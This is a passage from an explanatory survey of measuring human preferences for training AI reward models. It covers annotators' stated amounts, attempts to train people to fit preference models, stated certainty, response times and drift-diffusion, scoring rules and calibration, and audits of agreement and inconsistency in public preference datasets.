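A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. The amounts therefore contain consistent information that the choice-based model missed, but this result doesn't establish that they measure utility. A test in dollars favours a model trained on dollars, much as testing on choices favoured training on choices in Bansal and colleagues' study. The annotators also didn't pay anything, and Lichtenstein and Slovic's results suggest that people can give some features too much weight when they set prices.

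Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, so that a generous annotator doesn't dominate. This removes the effects of differences in wealth and in how people use the scale, but also any real difference in how much they care. Whitfill and Slocum accept this because they aim to learn a single developer's preferences. But a developer who has to weigh different users' wishes against each other would lose the information she needs.

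### Training people to fit the model

Developers can also try to make people's answers fit the model the developers already use. This matters most when people compare sequences of actions, because they may judge either the outcomes they see or the decisions behind them. The most common model assumes that people add up the rewards in each sequence and tend to prefer the one with the higher total, called the partial return. Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people instead respond to regret, which measures how far the actions fall short of the best ones available.

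In a delivery game, for example, a vehicle loses a point per move, gains a point per coin and gets 50 points for reaching its destination. Two clips of three moves each start five moves from the destination:

| Clip | Total in the clip | Best possible final score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects two coins while driving away | −1 | 41 | 4 |
| Drives straight towards the destination | −3 | 45 | 0 |

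With Bradley–Terry noise of standard size, a person who judges totals picks the first clip 88% of the time, and one who judges regret picks the second 98% of the time. If people judge regret but the developer assumes they judge totals, the learned rewards can be badly wrong. Both clips contain three moves, so a model that rewards only moves, coins and arrival must give coins a negative value to explain a preference for the second clip. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2022 study found regret predicted people's choices better than totals did and led to reward functions closer to what people wanted.

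Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then tried to steer people towards each model. They taught all participants the points in the game and compared each group with a control group:

| Intervention | People per group | Steering towards totals | Steering towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's total or regret | 39–43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
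| Teaching it in one game, then testing in another | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
| Changing the question | 9 | Small shift | No significant shift |

The first intervention can't be used in practice because it requires the developer to know the rewards she is trying to learn. Teaching people is feasible, but regret was hard to calculate, and people taught to use it reported more trouble concentrating in the new game. Training may also have been limited in how much it could change their answers, since untrained people already judged largely by regret.

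Rewording the question is the easiest intervention. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", and the other groups were asked either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a later version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider expected results. This wording shifted answers significantly towards regret, which the researchers had not intended. These effects are uncertain because the statistical tests use individual judgments as the unit of analysis, and the hundreds of judgments in each group came from only nine or ten people.

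More consistent answers also didn't always produce better reward functions. People trained to judge totals followed that model closely, but the reward functions learned from their answers performed poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits of what totals can identify.

One objection to all such training is that it changes the utilities the researcher is trying to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their utilities. Their experiment can support this distinction because they supplied the utilities, as points, and could check the learned rewards against them. An annotator who judges an assistant's handling of a real tenancy dispute brings her own utilities, and nobody can check whether training has changed only how she answers. If she cares about how carefully a decision is made but learns to rate only outcomes, her answers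 will fit the developer's model better but leave out something she wants.

When untrained annotators are asked "Which do you prefer?", each decides whether to judge outcomes or decisions, so leaving people untrained doesn't avoid the problem. A more precise question at least gets them all to answer the same question. But once a developer has trained people to follow a model, their agreement with it is no longer evidence that the model describes how people choose.

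## Measuring how sure people are

People can give the same comparison or rating whether they have a firm preference or are guessing. Researchers have tried to tell these apart by asking people how certain they are, timing their answers and counting how many others agree. The results are often called "confidence", but they measure different things. Stated certainty is the probability a person gives that her answer is right for her. Preference strength is how much more she wants one option than the other. Repeatability is the chance that she gives the same answer again, and agreement is the share of other people who give it.

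Suppose the woman judging letters for the tenant sees four pairs, always in the same order on the screen:

| Pair | Stated certainty | Preference strength | Repeatability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A letter and a copy with one spelling mistake | 99% | 0.1 | 99% | 99% |
| A threat of court action and a polite request, either of which could backfire | 60% | 20 | 95% | 55% |
| A blunt letter and an apologetic one, when she hates apologising | 99% | 10 | 99% | 30% |
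| Two letters she can't tell apart, so she picks the first | 50% | 0 | 100% | 70% |

In the second pair, she thinks one letter will get the ceiling repaired and the other will make the tenant lose his home, a difference of 100 units of utility. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the threatening letter is the right choice, so its expected advantage is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. She usually repeats her answer because she reasons the same way each time.

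A Bradley–Terry model fitted to her repeated answers would overestimate how much the spelling mistake matters to her, as it did with the bus that was a penny cheaper. A developer who weighted answers by stated certainty would make the same error. Both methods measure how easily she can tell which option she prefers. This is useful for finding unreliable answers, but it doesn't measure how much the choice matters to her.

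### Asking people how certain they are

In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), Enke and Graeber ran online experiments with more than 3,000 people. In one, participants named the sure amount of money they valued as much as a lottery, such as a 75% chance of $20. On the next screen, they stated how certain they were that the lottery's true value to them was within 50 cents of that amount. Someone who answered 70% had a cognitive uncertainty of 30%.

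Participants expressed some uncertainty about more than 80% of these valuations. Their uncertainty was strongly correlated with how much their answers varied when the same problem came up again. But people's percentages can be inaccurate even when the correlation is strong. If people who say they are 90%, 80% and 70% certain repeat their answers 75%, 65% and 55% of the time, the correlation is perfect, but every percentage is 15 points too high. A researcher could use such percentages to rank answers by reliability, but not as probabilities.

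The accuracy of the percentages seems to depend on the question format. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) cites psychological research in which people showed little general overconfidence on two-choice questions but a lot when they gave numerical intervals. This is encouraging for pairwise comparisons, but preferences have no answer key, so to check calibration a researcher has to ask about something observable, such as how likely the woman is to pick the same letter next week.

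Uncertainty can also bias answers. In Enke and Graeber's model, people who can't work out exactly what they want fall back partly on a middling default answer:

average answer = λ × true value + (1 − λ) × default.

The weight λ is smaller when the person is less sure. For example, someone might truly value a 90% chance of $20 at $18 and a 10% chance of $20 at $2. With a default of $10 and λ = 0.7, she would report $15.60 and $4.40. A researcher who took these answers as her true values would conclude that she treats a 90% chance as 78% and a 10% chance as 22%.

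Enke and Graeber found that uncertain participants' answers showed much more of this distortion. When participants stated no uncertainty about a valuation, the median answer showed essentially none. Uncertainty and distortion both increased when the researchers made the problems harder, for example by writing probabilities as algebraic expressions. Difficulty therefore causes at least part of the distortion that the standard gamble adds to health utilities. An annotator who isn't sure what mark to give a letter might similarly settle for a four out of seven.

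Pavlovic and colleagues showed 480 people images of digits and asked about each digit from 0 to 9 separately. People answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" rather than giving percentages. If an annotator says "yes" to 1, "unsure" to 7 and "no" to the rest, counting "yes" and "unsure" equally gives 1 and 7 a probability of ½ each. Counting "unsure" as half a "yes" gives 1 a probability of ⅔ and 7 a probability of ⅓. Averaging over about six annotators per image produces a soft label, which is a probability for each digit.

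The researchers then trained small neural networks on different labels and measured how far their predictions were from people's soft labels. The table shows the KL divergence for one network on images that annotators disagreed about, where lower is better:

| Training labels | Handwritten digits | Computer-blended digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 2.214 | 1.612 |
| Annotators' majority answer | 1.661 | 0.905 |
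| Soft labels, "unsure" counted as half | 0.669 | 0.479 |
| Soft labels, "unsure" counted fully | 0.660 | 0.468 |

How much weight "unsure" received made almost no difference. Keeping the spread of answers instead of only the majority mattered far more.

The original labels for the blended digits came from another model's probabilities. For about a third of the images, people's most popular answer differed from the original label. When another network was trained on the original labels, its confidence barely fell on images that made more people unsure (a correlation of −0.10). When it was trained on people's soft labels instead, the correlation was −0.72. The model's uncertainty was therefore a poor substitute for people's in this case, although Pavlovic and colleagues caution that results for digits may not extend to language.

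### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A scoring rule gives people or models a reason to state probabilities honestly. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event's true chance is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

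The last term doesn't depend on *p*, so the score is lowest when *p* = *q*. A rule with this property is strictly proper. The logarithmic loss used to train reward models is also strictly proper, but the absolute difference between *p* and the outcome isn't. Suppose the woman has a 60% chance of picking reply A:

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic loss | Expected absolute error |
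|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.673 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.984 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.40 | infinite | 0.40 |

A forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely minimises expected absolute error by claiming to be certain it will happen. The other two rules give the best expected score for reporting 60%, although the Brier score penalises a report of 50% only slightly more.

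When people are paid according to the Brier score, someone who dislikes risk may state a probability closer to 50% than she believes, to limit her possible losses. Enke and Graeber asked participants to guess which of two bags a computer had drawn coloured balls from, and avoided this problem by using the score to set the chance of winning a fixed $10 prize. Stating 60% for a bag gave an 84% chance of the prize if the balls came from that bag and 64% if they didn't.

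Such a rule is harder to apply to preferences. A researcher could pay the woman to predict her own answer next week, but she could then claim to be certain and deliberately repeat her answer. Paying her to predict other people's answers would avoid this problem but would measure her knowledge of other people instead of her own certainty.

Researchers often report expected calibration error instead of the Brier score. They group predictions by stated probability, compare each group's average probability with how often the predictions came true, and average the gaps. This measure doesn't reward informative predictions. Suppose people choose A 90% of the time in half of all pairs and 30% of the time in the other half. A model that predicts 60% for every pair has no calibration error, and so does a model that predicts 90% for the first half and 30% for the second. The second model has the better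 Brier score, 0.15 compared with 0.24.

### The drift-diffusion model

Asking people how sure they are takes up their time, but software can record how long they take to answer without any extra effort from them. People generally answer easy questions faster than hard ones. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites experiments that found this when people judged which of two numbers was larger, picked favourite colours and chose between gambles. Oddly, this means people spend the most time on choices between options they value almost equally, where a mistake would matter least to them.

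The drift-diffusion model explains both what people choose and how long they take. A person gathers evidence about two options, which moves a running total up when it favours A and down when it favours B. The total starts at zero and rises by an average of *v* per second, with random noise of variance 1 per second added. She picks A if the total reaches a barrier at *a*, and B if it reaches one at −*a*. (This *a* is not the utility of reply A.) The drift *v* is larger when she finds A more clearly better, and *a* is larger when she is more careful.

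We can derive her choices and average time in two steps:

1. The average of exp(−2*v* × total) stays at its starting value of 1, because the effects of drift and noise on it cancel. If P is the chance of picking A, then P exp(−2*av*) + (1 − P) exp(2*av*) = 1. Solving this gives P = 1/(1 + exp(−2*av*)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a utility difference of 2*av*.
2. The noise averages out, so the average final total is *v* × mean time. It is also *a*P − *a*(1 − P) = *a*(2P − 1), which equals *a* tanh(*av*), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The mean time is therefore (*a*/*v*) tanh(*av*).

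If we score each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, the average is 2P − 1. Dividing this by the mean time gives *v*/*a*, the drift relative to the barrier. For a barrier of 1:

| Quantity | *v* = 0.5 | *v* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking A | 73.1% | 98.2% |
| Average signed choice | 0.462 | 0.964 |
| Mean time in seconds | 0.924 | 0.482 |
| Average signed choice divided by mean time | 0.5 | 2 |

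Response times help most with easy pairs. If *v* rises from 2 to 3, the chance of picking A increases only from 98.2% to 99.8%, a change that would take hundreds of answers to detect, but the mean time falls by about 31%, from 0.48 to 0.33 seconds.

Response times can also separate how strongly someone prefers an option from how carefully they answer. Someone with a drift of 1 and a barrier of 0.5 picks A 73.1% of the time, and so does someone with a drift of 0.5 and a barrier of 1. But the first person takes 0.23 seconds on average and the second takes 0.92, so the researcher can tell that the first has the stronger preference and answers less carefully.

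Response times still don't make utilities comparable between people, because doubling a person's drift, barrier and noise together would leave her choices and times unchanged. The model also gives the pair with the spelling mistake a high drift, because she chooses quickly and consistently once she has read both letters. Choosing between the threat and the polite request would probably take her longer, even though that choice matters far more to her, so a fast answer is better evidence that a choice was easy than that it mattered.

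### Preferences without a noise model

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times without assuming a drift-diffusion model or any particular error distribution. Without such an assumption, a researcher can't conclude from choices alone that someone who usually picks A has a higher average utility for A. For example, the woman might prefer A by 1 unit on 70% of days, but prefer B by 4 units on the other 30%, when she is afraid of the landlord. She would pick A 70% of the time, but her average utility difference would be 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, which favours B.

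Response times would reveal this if larger differences produce faster answers, because she would pick B unusually quickly. If *p* is the share of choices for A, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' criterion is

share of B choices made by time *t* ≤ *p*/(1 − *p*) × share of A choices made by time *t*,

for every *t*. Multiplying both sides by 1 − *p* gives a simpler version. At every cut-off time, the answers so far must include at least as many for A as for B. If so, differences of any given size or more favour A at least as often as B, so A's average utility must be at least as high. The woman's answers fail the test, because her fast choices are all for B.

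This criterion is valid under the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that it recovers the right preference whenever the noise is symmetric, as it is in both models, and also when a drift-diffusion model generated the data.

If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank two options that the person has never compared. Suppose she picks A over B 80% of the time and A over C 90% of the time. The researcher looks up a particular percentile of the times she took to pick A, which is (1 − *p*)/*p*:

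| Pair | Share choosing A | Percentile to use | Time at that percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80% | 25th | 4 seconds |
| A and C | 90% | 11th | 3 seconds |

This percentile works because of the symmetry. If her utility difference varies symmetrically around 2, it is above 4 as often as it is below 0, and she picks B when it is below 0. Her fastest choices of A are those with a difference above 4, so the time at this percentile is how long she takes when the difference is 4, twice its average. A longer time therefore means a smaller average difference. In the example, B is closer to A in utility than C is, so she prefers B to C. Using the mean or median time could give the wrong answer.

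These mathematical results hold if response times depend only on the size of the momentary utility difference, or if any extra noise in them is independent and doesn't reverse this pattern. In the published version, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) report "remarkable prediction accuracy" when they apply the method. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025), in *Who Likes It More?*, extend response-time methods to group preferences in surveys and estimate how far response biases distort the answers.

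### Reading time and distraction

Reading time can hide the difference between an easy choice and a hard one. Suppose the woman takes 60 seconds to read two letters before weighing them up. In the example with drifts of 0.5 and 2, her mean times become 60.9 and 60.5 seconds. Dividing signed choices by these times makes the second preference look 2.1 times as strong as the first, though its drift is four times as large. The choices alone would give almost the same ratio, so timing her adds almost no information. Subtracting a constant reading time would help only if all the letters took equally long to read.

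Distraction can distort the estimate as much. If one answer in twenty includes a 30-second phone call, the mean time rises by 1.5 seconds. For the pair with a drift of 2, the ratio then falls from 2 to 0.49, about the same as for a pair with a drift of 0.5 and no distraction.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Shen Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the ratio of choices to response times to learn utilities that are weighted sums of features. In simulations based on three real-world datasets, response times sped up learning, particularly for strong preferences. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that such methods need repeated questions or a fixed set of options, which large AI preference datasets usually lack.

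ResponseRank uses only the order of the response times. It groups similar comparisons, such as those by the same annotator, and sorts each group from fastest to slowest. It then trains a reward model to predict larger utility differences for faster answers. Take a group of two comparisons, and let *s*₁ be the predicted difference between the chosen and rejected replies in the faster one and *s*₂ the difference in the slower one. The method uses the Plackett–Luce model to maximise

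exp(*s*₁)/(exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + 1) × exp(*s*₂)/(exp(*s*₂) + 1).

The 1 represents an imaginary comparison with no difference. This comparison must rank last, so the model also learns which reply won. If the faster answer has a difference of 2 and the slower one a difference of 1, the expression equals 0.49. Swapping the differences reduces it to 0.22, whereas a Bradley–Terry model gives both cases the same likelihood. The method is identical to Bradley–Terry when a group has only one comparison.

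Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated choices and response times, some of them from a drift-diffusion model. The method needed only 61% to 83% as much data as a Bradley–Terry model to reach the same accuracy. Shuffling the response times made the results worse, so the improvement depended on the information in them.

Recorded response times didn't help. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of AI replies and said whether their preference was slight or clear. They compared three signals of preference strength by how much each raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, over training on choices alone:

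| Signal | Result |
|---|---|
| Recorded response time | Poor performance, with no useful signal |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 points higher |

The recorded times may have failed because annotators also spent time rating several qualities and justifying their choices. Response times might still help in a simpler task. Stated strength is noisy too, since people in the repeat study often changed even their "much better" answers.

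Agreement worked best, but it requires several answers to each pair, whereas response times require no extra answers. The result doesn't show that agreement measures how much people care. Pairs on which all four annotators agree are less likely to be mislabelled, so emphasising them could improve accuracy even if every preference were weak.

### Matching models to the spread of answers

Developers who collect several answers to a question often keep only the majority answer. If six of ten annotators choose reply A over reply B in each of 100 pairs, the majority labels are all A, so a model minimises its logarithmic loss by predicting A with certainty, although a 60% prediction would be right. If the developer instead keeps one randomly chosen answer per pair, about 60 labels are A and 40 are B, and the best single prediction is 60%.

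*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in classifiers. It examines temperature scaling, a common way to adjust a trained model's confidence by dividing its scores by a single number. In a reward model, this would mean re-estimating the noise scale. For example, dividing a score difference of 3 by 2 reduces the predicted chance of choosing the better reply from 95% to 82% without changing the ranking.

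In a simulated example, annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of items. Fitting the temperature to majority labels reduced calibration error from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against those labels, but increased it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn at random from the annotators. A developer who checked only the majority labels would have thought that calibration had improved.

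Tao and colleagues also used two datasets with many human answers per item. CIFAR-10H has about 51 labels for each small photograph, and ChaosNLI has 100 judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the calibration error measured against people's individual answers, for one model on each dataset:

| How the temperature was set | Photographs | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 4.97% | 27.79% |
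| Majority labels | 4.29% | 10.55% |
| Majority labels, softened by the model's average doubt | 1.57% | 4.16% |
| One human answer per item | 1.45% | 2.82% |
| All human answers | 1.51% | 3.22% |

In these tests, keeping one random answer per item worked about as well as keeping them all, and better than keeping only the majority answer. One answer is enough here because the method fits only a single number, unlike a large network, which could memorise its labels.

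The study's other two datasets contained skin images with simulated dermatologists' labels, and none of the four datasets concerned preferences. For preference data, matching the spread of answers would let a model predict how likely the next annotator is to choose A, but it wouldn't show why annotators disagree.

### Automated raters that give probabilities

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language models to compare two replies and state the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the second. They trained one version on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each to predict the share of labels that favoured the second reply. They trained another on 50,000 pairs with one label each, giving each prediction a reward of 1 minus its Brier score, or zero if the output contained no valid probability. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, the expected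 reward is highest when the model states the true share of people who prefer the second reply.

But the labels came from Google's model Gemini-2.5-Flash, which judged each pair while playing randomly chosen characters. The test set contained 1,000 prompts with ten such labels each. Squared error compares the predicted probability with the share of labels that favoured the second reply:

| Method | Gemma-2-9B, squared error | Gemma-2-9B, calibration error | Qwen-2.5-7B, squared error | Qwen-2.5-7B, calibration error |
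|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's probabilities | 0.116 | 12.9% | 0.178 | 21.0% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 8.3% | 0.117 | 15.3% |
| Trained on ten labels per pair | 0.097 | 9.7% | 0.114 | 13.4% |
| Trained with the Brier reward | 0.076 | 8.8% | 0.089 | 10.2% |

The Brier reward gave the lowest squared error for both models. Temperature scaling had a lower calibration error on Gemma, which contradicts the paper's claim that its methods beat the alternatives on every measure. Even the best squared error, 0.076, corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points. Some of this comes from random variation in ten labels, but the typical miss would still be at least 23 points without it.

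Li and colleagues conclude that, for the same number of labels, labeling many pairs once is better than labeling a few pairs ten times. But the two versions they compared also used different training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that choice. The Brier reward made the models less sensitive to the order of the replies. When the researchers swapped the replies, Qwen's preferred reply stayed the same in 90% of pairs, up from 65% for the original model's probabilities.

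In another test, on about 1,000 pairs of replies, each judged by three people, Gemma trained with the Brier reward agreed with the human majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This test measured only which reply the model preferred, so it can't show whether people would choose a reply about 60% of the time when the model gives it a 60% chance.

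## Audits of the preference data used to train AI

Auditors look for instability, bias and disagreement in answers that someone has already collected. They can study far more answers than researchers running an experiment can, including some that have trained real AI systems, but they can't choose the questions. If nobody repeated a question or swapped the order of the replies when the answers were collected, an auditor can't do so afterwards.

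Public datasets often lack the records an auditor needs. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that very few contain several annotations of the same item. HelpSteer2 does, but it doesn't identify its annotators, so an auditor can measure how much they disagreed but can't tell whether a few unusual people caused most of the disagreement.

### Agreement between annotators

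Researchers who collect preference data usually report how often their annotators agree. OpenAI did so in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT. Anthropic compared its researchers' answers with those of crowdworkers in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

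*Safe RLHF* (2023) and *RMB* (2024) report separate figures for helpfulness and harm. *HREF* (2024) compares each annotator's answer with those of the other annotators. NVIDIA released ratings of single replies in *HelpSteer2* (2024) and graded comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). Crowdworkers for *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) assessed how well assistants support users' control over decisions. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) covers persuasive arguments, *AttuneBench* (2026) covers emotional conversations, and *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) covers dementia care.

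| Year | Source | What people judged | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Best of four texts | about 60% | about 0.47 |
| 2020 | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Pairs of summaries | 72% | about 0.44 |
| 2022 | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Replies | 72.6% | about 0.45 |
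| 2022 | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Pairs of replies | about 63% | about 0.26 |
| 2023 | *Safe RLHF* | Helpfulness | 69.0% | about 0.38 |
| 2023 | *Safe RLHF* | Safety | 66.5% | about 0.33 |
| 2023 | *Safe RLHF* | One overall preference | 61.7% | about 0.23 |
| 2024 | *RMB* | Helpfulness | 70% | about 0.40 |
| 2024 | *RMB* | Harmlessness | 86% | about 0.72 |
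| 2024 | *HREF* | Pairs of replies | 67.0% | – |
| 2024 | *HelpSteer2* | Helpfulness marks | – | 0.706, weighted |
| 2025 | *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Graded comparisons | – | 0.890, weighted |
| 2025 | *HumanAgencyBench* | Marks for replies | – | 0.320 |
| 2026 | *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Pairs of arguments | 56.0% | 0.118 |
| 2026 | *AttuneBench* | Pairs of replies | 57.6% | −0.02 to 0.23 |
| 2026 | *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Pairs of replies | – | 0.52 |

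The values marked "about" in the last column assume that answers split evenly among the options.

Agreement rates depend on the number of options. Two people choosing at random agree half the time with two options, but only a quarter of the time with four. The researchers in the 2019 study agreed on 60% of choices among four texts, which is 35 points above chance out of a possible 75. For choices between two texts, 73% agreement would be about the same proportion of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The apparent improvement from 60% in 2019 to 72% in 2020 therefore disappears after adjusting for the number of options.

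Agreement rates also depend on how hard the comparisons are. In the 2020 study, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least skilled labelers and hardest comparisons to about 85%. *HREF* reports rates from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 categories of task. A developer could raise agreement by pairing good replies with terrible ones. Leaving out ties, as the 2020 study did when comparing its labelers with its researchers, also raises agreement.

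OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time in 2022, while Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with researchers 63% of the time. Anthropic's figure may be lower because the researchers and crowdworkers may have understood the task differently. More careful selection of annotators doesn't seem to explain the difference. OpenAI gave its labelers a screening test, while Anthropic selected crowdworkers mainly for how well they wrote and didn't filter them by agreement. But a second group of OpenAI labelers, who took no screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

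Annotators can disagree because of the question they are asked. Crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall preference. If one reply is more helpful and the other is safer, annotators asked for an overall preference must each decide how much each quality counts.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

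alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

The expected disagreement is how often two answers drawn at random from the whole dataset would differ. People disagreed on 44% of the pairs in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, compared with about 50% expected by chance, so alpha is about 0.12. Alpha also accounts for some answers being more common than others. If annotators call 90% of replies acceptable, two random answers match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), so raw agreement of 82% gives an alpha of zero. Alpha also works when items have different numbers of annotators, and on an ordered scale it can count large differences more heavily than small ones. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa, for several, correct for chance in a similar way.

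Chance-corrected agreement can be zero even when annotators are careful. In a check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how assistants use remembered preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of situations and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was zero. There was only one rejection, which is too few to tell whether the annotators would agree on which pairs to reject.

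The HelpSteer values are high partly because they use quadratic weights, which count a gap of one point only a sixteenth as much as a gap of four. The 0.890 for *HelpSteer3-Preference* is compatible with a typical gap of about 0.9 points between two annotators' preference scores. Quality control also raises the values. Kappa for helpfulness in *HelpSteer2* rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after at least two people reviewed each annotation, though such review can remove sincere disagreement as well as mistakes.

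Low agreement between people can make an AI judge look better than it is. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model matched the human majority on 72.0% of the pairs, while two people matched each other on only 56.0%. These figures aren't comparable, because a majority answer is easier to predict than a single person's. The researchers also ran a fairer test, in which they left out one person and compared how well that person and the model agreed with the remaining annotators. The model did at least as well as the person in 84.1% of comparisons.

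Agreement between annotators can also test whether stated preference strength is meaningful. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) withheld one annotator's judgment in HelpSteer3 and predicted it from the others' judgments. The withheld annotator agreed with strong preferences only 3.65 percentage points more often than with weak ones. Agreement was 100% when the strength labels were checked against the same judgments that had produced them, because that check was circular.

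### Similar prompts, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated and similar prompts in two public datasets to find out whether annotators agree with themselves. In PRISM, people from many countries talked to AI models in late 2023. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant scored every reply from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 Americans rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100, without seeing any replies.

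Ghafouri and colleagues converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and matched prompts with similar embeddings. They counted a matched pair as inconsistent if the same person's scores for the two items differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
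| Median annotator's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, reply and model were all identical. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no plausible basis for a preference | 25 (57%) | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a standard reply to a greeting |
| Constructed preference: a judgment formed on the spot | 14 (32%) | Scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
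| Measurement artifact: confusion or carelessness | 4 (9%) | Scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Scores of 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political statement |

A constructed preference is one that a person forms only when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. In laboratory experiments, for example, people sometimes put a higher price on one option but choose the other. Similarly, the same person may find a neutral reply about Kanye West balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. Ghafouri and colleagues also attribute large effects of wording to constructed preferences. One PluriHarms annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded version.

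They then examined how inconsistency affects verdicts about harm. Annotators with below-median inconsistency gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the others. According to the paper, removing the more inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

### Problems with the audit's inferences

Many of the inconsistent pairs in PRISM were scores for different replies. Of the 136 pairs, only 65 were scores for the same reply, and only 44 of those also involved the same model. A robustness check in the paper's appendix gives a much higher rate of inconsistency at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% (24,138 of 43,933 pairs). This count probably includes many pairs of different replies to one opening prompt, which PRISM collected so that people could compare them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that scores within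 one conversation typically spanned 52 points. The median annotator's 56.4% also seems to include pairs of different replies.

The PluriHarms figure of 35.7% also counts some sensible answers as inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues judged only three of the seven prompt pairs to be equivalent, and in the other four they expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful. Their appendix classifies 27% of the ratings of these four pairs, roughly 106 cases, as consistent because the annotator scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. The 35.7% figure includes these cases as inconsistent. Their later figure of 11.6% is a better measure. It counts gaps above 30 points on equivalent pairs and gaps above 15 points in the wrong direction on the others.

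Similar embeddings don't guarantee similar meanings. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge how similar in meaning 90 pairs of AI replies were, and found a correlation of only 0.417 between those judgments and embedding similarity. They used a different embedding model and studied replies instead of prompts, but their result is a reason to check matched pairs by hand, as Ghafouri and colleagues did for the seven pairs in PluriHarms.

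The 15-point threshold is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. If these shifts follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% of them exceed one standard deviation in either direction, however small or large the shifts are. The share of shifts above the threshold is therefore a poor measure of how noisy the annotators are.

Non-attitudes make up 57% of the 44 repeated items, but Ghafouri and colleagues selected only items whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so this figure doesn't show how common non-attitudes are across all annotations. They don't report how many identical items received similar scores. They also assigned the categories by judgment, partly according to whether they could imagine a stable preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classed as non-attitudes. They acknowledge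 that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical. The same greeting might also score 100 beside poor replies and 50 beside better ones.

The analysis of harm verdicts uses a different measure of inconsistency, which divides the variance of a person's scores within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected for a random selection of that person's scores. The prompts within a theme differ, so someone who carefully distinguishes mild from serious requests can look inconsistent.

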